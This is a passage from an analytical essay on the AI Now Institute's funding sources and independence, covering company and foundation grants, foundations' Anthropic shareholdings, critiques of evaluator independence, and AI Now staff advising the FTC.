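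The most interesting gap is market power. Whittaker and colleagues listed "a highly concentrated AI sector" among the reasons why companies escape responsibility for harm, but none of their ten recommendations concerned antitrust law. By 2023, after the company money had stopped, concentrated power was the institute's main subject. Company ties may have kept antitrust off the agenda until then, but the change could equally be due to new leadership at AI Now and a wider revival of interest in antitrust among US regulators. The second explanation seems more likely, because Whittaker and colleagues were willing to embarrass Google over Maven and Dragonfly. But a company may tolerate criticism of a single project more easily than a campaign to break it up.

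AI Now's early reports also fell short on disclosure. They named the founders' employers, but the main text of the 2018 report and the opening pages of the 2017 report list no funders. Readers of the passages on DeepMind would not have learned there that the company was, or would become, a supporter. AI Now may have already listed its funders on its website, as it did by 2024, but many people read a report without checking the publisher's website.

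Disclosure in the reports therefore can't have protected the criticism. Mixed funding is a more plausible explanation, since MacArthur's $1.5 million for general support would have helped the institute withstand the loss of a small company grant, though the size of the company grants is unknown. The institute's place inside a university and its staff's convictions may also have helped.

The two reports show that company support did not stop AI Now from criticising its supporters in public. They can't show what its staff decided not to write, because that would require comparing AI Now with an institute that had the same people but no company ties.

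### Jobs can bind more tightly than grants

The clearest pressure on AI Now came through Whittaker's job at Google. In April 2019, four months after the second report, she told colleagues that Google was changing her role and that, to stay, she would have to give up her work on AI ethics and at AI Now. She called this retaliation for organising the walkout, which Google denied. She stayed at AI Now and left Google in July 2019, the month her farewell note to colleagues became public, though accounts of the date differ.

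If her account is right, Google made her choose between her salary and the institute. AI Now could have coped more easily with losing a grant, since by 2019 it had several foundations to rely on. But the dispute was at least as much about her organising inside Google as about her research, so it does not show that Google was punishing AI Now for its findings.

Crawford, by contrast, kept her post at Microsoft Research and went on criticising the industry, notably in *Atlas of AI* (2021), her book on the labour, minerals and energy behind the technology. Microsoft may give its researchers more freedom than Google did, or Crawford may have been easier to tolerate because she was not leading protests against her own employer. According to Data & Society, its founder, danah boyd, also still worked at Microsoft Research in 2023, six years after the company's last grant to the institute.

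Dual affiliation does not always end in a confrontation, but it gives a company leverage over a researcher even after its grants end. Data & Society's published gift criteria cover donors but not outside jobs, and AI Now's ban has the same gap. An institute could close it by barring staff from writing about their outside employers. At AI Now in 2018, that rule would have kept Whittaker from working on the passages about Maven and Dragonfly.

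## Whether foundation money brings its own dependence

When AI Now gave up company money, it came to depend on a small group of foundations. All of its recorded funding since 2022 came from MacArthur, Ford, Omidyar Network or Humanity AI, a pooled fund that the other three helped start. MacArthur gave 57% of it. The Open Society Foundations, the Mozilla Foundation and Luminate also supported AI Now in 2024, in unknown amounts, so the real concentration is probably lower. Still, an institute with so few large funders has reason to care what they want.

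The AI Now Institute says on its About page that its funding "in general" supports broad goals and "is not earmarked to specific projects". It also says that it lets no funder, past or present, dictate its areas of research or influence its findings. Outsiders can check the statement about earmarking against the foundations' descriptions of their grants, but they have much less evidence for judging whether funders influence the findings.

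### What the grants are for

AI Now's statement about earmarking was accurate until 2026. From 2022 to 2025, Ford and MacArthur gave $1,412,500, all of which they described as core, general or flexible support. Omidyar Network gave $100,000 without stating a purpose. In 2026, MacArthur gave $2 million for national security and AI, and Humanity AI gave $500,000 for labour, climate and government. About 62% of the recorded money since 2022 now has a stated subject, but AI Now's website still included the words "in general" in November 2026.

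The missing amounts could reverse that balance. General support would again be the larger share if the other foundations gave about $1.1 million or more of it, which is not a lot for several big funders over four years.

A funder can name a subject without dictating a conclusion. AI Now could use a national security grant to argue for stricter or looser limits on military AI, and there is no sign that MacArthur asked for either. But AI Now's promise covers "areas of research" as well as findings, and a $2 million grant for one area is bound to affect how the institute divides its time.

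MacArthur's money seems to have followed AI Now's interest in national security. *Aspiration*, MacArthur's list of its grants to AI Now's former fiscal sponsor, describes the $300,000 of 2025 as support for AI Now "as it continues to build" its national security work. A year later MacArthur gave the $2 million to "help scale" that work. Both phrases imply that the work had already begun. In 2018, when MacArthur's main grant was for general support, AI Now also wrote at length about Google's work for the Pentagon.

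This doesn't rule out steering by foundations. A small institute may take up a subject because it expects a foundation to like it, and the foundation can then truthfully say that it is backing existing work. The money most likely affects the scale of the work. AI Now would probably have worked on national security without the $2 million, but with fewer people.

The AI Now Institute's staff list is slight evidence that it has some freedom from its funders in choosing what to work on. It has a senior fellow for economic and national security and an adviser on geopolitics, which fits MacArthur's grants. But it also has two people working on healthcare, which no recorded grant since 2022 mentions. Either AI Now is spending general support on a subject it chose, or a funder whose grant is missing from the record is paying for that work.

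Foundations may have more influence over the field as a whole than over any one group. Humanity AI's partners plan to spend more than $500 million over five years. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, each must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, work, personal security and the protection of artists. That much money for a few subjects can draw research groups toward them without anyone telling the groups what to study. MacArthur's first $10 million of related grants also included $500,000 for Data & Society and $1 million for New America, so several of the best-known critics of the technology industry now share a large funder.

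The "industrial selection" that Bak-Coleman and colleagues described in company funding could also happen with foundation funding. The MacArthur Foundation wants the public and policymakers to understand that "Silicon Valley's vision for AI is not inevitable", which is close to what AI Now has argued for years. MacArthur doesn't need to pressure a group that shares its view. But if AI Now's staff came to think that industry concentration was mostly harmless, they would have good reason to worry about their next grant.

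A technology company has the same power as a foundation to choose its critics, and it also has profits to protect. MacArthur loses no sales when AI Now reaches an unwelcome conclusion. That difference is the best argument for preferring foundation money, but it holds only if the foundations have no large financial interest in the companies AI Now studies.

### Fortunes made in technology

The two largest recorded funders since 2022 have endowments that came from cars and insurance. Omidyar Network has a closer connection to technology, since its founder, Pierre Omidyar, made his fortune at eBay. The Washington Examiner's *This billionaire could gain from the ‘anti-monopoly’ summit he’s sponsoring* reports that Omidyar still gets a considerable share of his wealth from eBay while sponsoring a conference whose main speakers often attack its competitor Amazon.

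A commercial motive is possible, since AI Now has attacked Amazon too, and eBay might gain if regulators restrained its rival. But AI Now's work can be explained without one. The institute has also criticised Google, Microsoft and Uber, and Omidyar Network's only confirmed direct grant is a small part of its income.

The Mozilla Foundation is connected to Google through the company it owns, which makes the Firefox browser. That company has long earned most of its income from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. AI Now's ban doesn't cover these payments because they buy search traffic and are not donations, even if some of the money reaches the institute through a Mozilla grant. But they give Mozilla a stake in antitrust policy, because it would lose heavily if a court or regulator stopped Google from paying for default placement. Kak, now AI Now's co-executive director,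 was a policy adviser at Mozilla earlier in her career. It is hard to say how much any of this matters without knowing the size of Mozilla's grant.

### Ford and Omidyar Network's shares in Anthropic

Two of AI Now's funders have bought shares directly in a leading AI company. In spring 2024, Ford invested $5 million in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Omidyar Network invested $1.5 million. The Nathan Cummings Foundation, which is not a known funder of AI Now, invested $1 million. The original report, ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, says the three bought just under 250,000 shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Ford is an investor in ImpactAlpha, a news site about investing for social benefit, but the figures look sound. Omidyar Network (2024) reported buying just under 50,000 shares, about a fifth of the total, and it paid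 a fifth of the cost.

The investors said they wanted to influence Anthropic's behavior. Mike Kubzansky, then head of Omidyar Network, told ImpactAlpha that their main request was for workers to have a say when companies introduce AI. Ford's head of mission investments, Roy Swan, praised Anthropic's focus on safety. The three foundations had no special agreement with Anthropic and supplied less than 1% of the money in the FTX sale, so Kubzansky was "under no illusions" about their influence. They accepted that their names might help Anthropic look more responsible than it was, and said they would sell if the company failed to live up to its values.

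In explaining its investment in Anthropic, Omidyar Network praised the company's long-term benefit trust, which oversees some board seats, as a buffer against direct influence from investors. It also hoped that investors like itself would help protect the company's mission. But if the trust does limit investors' influence, it presumably limits well-meaning investors too, which weakens Omidyar Network's case for investing.

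In 2026, before Anthropic's stock market listing, ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* reported that the combined stake had risen about 30-fold. It gave the original cost as $5 million, while ImpactAlpha's first story gave $7.5 million, so the stake was worth roughly $150 million to $225 million. If Ford's shares rose as much, they were worth about $150 million, over a hundred times its recorded grants to AI Now since 2022. The article treats the stakes as current, but it is unclear whether the foundations still held them when Anthropic listed in November 2026.

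Even $150 million is only about 1% of Ford's endowment, which was $16 billion in 2024. Ford usually invests through diversified funds, which very probably hold far more in Microsoft, Google and Amazon. On purely financial grounds, its exposure to technology shares should worry AI Now's readers more than its Anthropic stake. The stake still matters because Ford and Omidyar Network chose Anthropic and publicly praised it, so a harsh AI Now report on the company would embarrass them a little.

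AI Now's writing about Anthropic's governance is therefore a useful test. On 4 November 2026, about two weeks before the listing, the institute announced a guest report by Maroussia Lévesque on whether AI companies' corporate structures hold them to their missions. Publishing on this subject then counts slightly in AI Now's favour, since Anthropic's structure was one of the main reasons its funders gave for investing.

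The problem is likely to grow. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, or seven times Ford's endowment in 2024. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. AI Now's ban would presumably cover a fund that a company sets up with its own shares, but as worded it would allow a grant from a foundation endowed by a co-founder, who might still own a large amount of Anthropic stock.

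### Bak-Coleman's parallel case

Joe Bak-Coleman, who also co-wrote the studies of industry influence on social media research, has made this argument about a different group of organisations. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, twelve research organisations that want AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. He describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then set up the evaluators. Staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and doubts that putting a charity in the middle removes the influence.

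Bak-Coleman takes his standard from METR, a member of the forum that tests advanced AI models. METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former company employees have sold theirs. He answers that individual good faith is irrelevant because the public has to be able to trust the structure.

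He does not discuss AI Now, whose links to the industry's money are weaker. Ford and Omidyar Network bought their Anthropic shares years after AI Now opened, and no AI investor is known to have created the institute to oversee a company. A conflict of interest would also matter less at AI Now, because readers can judge its published arguments for themselves, while the public may have to trust an evaluator inside a company who sees evidence that nobody else can check.

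Bak-Coleman shows that the evaluators have many ties, but not that any of them softened an evaluation. Applied strictly, his standard would also disqualify nearly all foundation-funded research on the industry, because almost every large endowment owns technology shares. The size and closeness of a tie have to matter, and AI Now's known ties to Anthropic look minor on both measures. A reasonable outsider would still want to know about them when reading AI Now's work on the company.

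### Advisers at the Federal Trade Commission

Conservative critics are more concerned with foundations' influence on government. They point to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law and shares responsibility for antitrust. In November 2021 its chair, Lina Khan, recruited three of AI Now's leaders. The FTC named Whittaker senior adviser on AI to the chair, and Kak and Sarah Myers West senior advisers on AI. All three came from New York University and belonged to an informal AI Strategy Group in the agency's Office of Policy Planning.

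The announcement did not mention pay. Kak and Myers West were probably unpaid, judging by job descriptions that Fox News obtained. In August 2022 the FTC amended their duties to include "supporting Bureau staff on cases and enforcement matters". The following month, Khan used nearly the same words in a letter to senators to describe the work of the FTC's unpaid consultants. I found no similar match for Whittaker, so whether she was paid is less certain.

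If the government did not pay them, someone else may have, most likely the university or AI Now. Foundation grants may then have indirectly paid for advice to a regulator. It is not known whether any of the three kept an outside salary. RealClearMarkets' *Beware of Unpaid Consultants In Federal Agencies* (2023), a critical opinion piece, argues that Congress should find out why so many accomplished people were willing to do important work without pay.

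The agency's unpaid consultants had to follow federal ethics law. They filed confidential financial disclosures. Ethics staff reviewed the consultants before they started and advised them on conflicts and outside jobs. Consultants could see confidential information when their duties required it, but signed non-disclosure agreements. The agency's rules barred them from making policy decisions or managing staff. The FTC (2022) added, in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, that consultants could not take part in particular matters that directly affected their own finances or those of an outside employer.

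These rules would have stopped an adviser from working on a case that stood to enrich her employer. They do much less to address the influence of shared beliefs. If a foundation wants tougher antitrust enforcement, an adviser from a group it funds can recommend it without anyone gaining financially, so the ethics rules may not apply.

The FTC's Office of Inspector General found that the programme lacked a comprehensive system of controls and that the agency chose its unpaid experts without uniformity or transparency, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022). The practice began late in the Trump administration and grew under Khan, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts* (2022). In a letter from the Office of Senator Lee (2022), eight Republican senators raised the audit and said the policy office had at least 14 unpaid consultants.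 Khan replied that there were nine, and that the other five were federal staff on loan, a management fellow and a temporary appointee.

The audit criticised how the agency recruited and supervised people. The critics have weaker evidence on the separate question of whether a donor arranged the appointments.

### Did Omidyar place them there?

In *A Leftist Billionaire Vowed To ‘Reimagine Capitalism.’*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, Rosiak (2024) claims that Omidyar "colonized" the agency through groups he funded. He writes that by January 2024 all four officials on AI Now's website had been hired as advisers while "apparently" still working at the institute. InfluenceWatch repeats the broader claim that Omidyar-funded groups, including AI Now, used their influence to place people in the Biden administration. In a similar article, Fox News counted at least five advisers from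 AI Now and stressed that the Open Society Foundations and Ford had also funded the institute. AI Now did not respond to Fox's questions.

Rosiak's dates are misleading. Kak finished her term at the agency in 2022, according to her AI Now Institute biography. A July 2023 news story listed by the institute already calls Myers West a former adviser. Neither was working for both organisations in January 2024, although they may have earlier.

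The timing of the grants also fits his theory badly. Omidyar Network's only confirmed direct grant to AI Now dates from June 2023, about a year and a half after Khan recruited the three. Some Omidyar money did reach AI Now before the appointments, through Luminate, whose proportional share of the grant from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative comes to about $255,000. That was a modest amount compared with the grants from MacArthur and Sloan.

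Rosiak quotes Reset, an Omidyar group, to show intent. Reset hoped for antitrust action under Biden and promised to support a "constellation" of organisations. The claim that it planned to "implant its people" in government is Rosiak's own paraphrase. The passages he quotes are about policy and grants, not appointments.

Khan and AI Now describe an ordinary search for expertise. The FTC told senators that its staff looked for skills the agency lacked and approached people known for them, without advertising the posts. The AI Now Institute says its leaders "were invited to advise" the agency and calls this an honour. Both the agency and the institute have an interest in giving this account. But Kak had researched biometric regulation and Myers West had researched technology and labour, so their qualifications are easy to see.

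The critics are right that the same few foundations funded many of the people around Khan. She had been legal director of the Open Markets Institute, and her chief of staff, Sarah Miller, had led the American Economic Liberties Project. Both groups campaign against monopolies, and both received money from Omidyar Network, Ford and the Open Society Foundations. The field is so small that almost any chair who wanted tougher enforcement would have ended up recruiting people these foundations had supported.

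The foundations' real influence probably came earlier, when their grants helped create a pool of critics from which a sympathetic regulator could recruit. Fox News notes that the agency credited advisers from AI Now in a report to Congress and at least two web posts, and that it adopted a policy statement on biometric data about a month after AI Now called for stricter rules in April 2023. AI Now's call is unlikely to have prompted the statement, because a month is very little time for an agency to write and approve one, but the advisers may have contributed to it while they worked at the agency.
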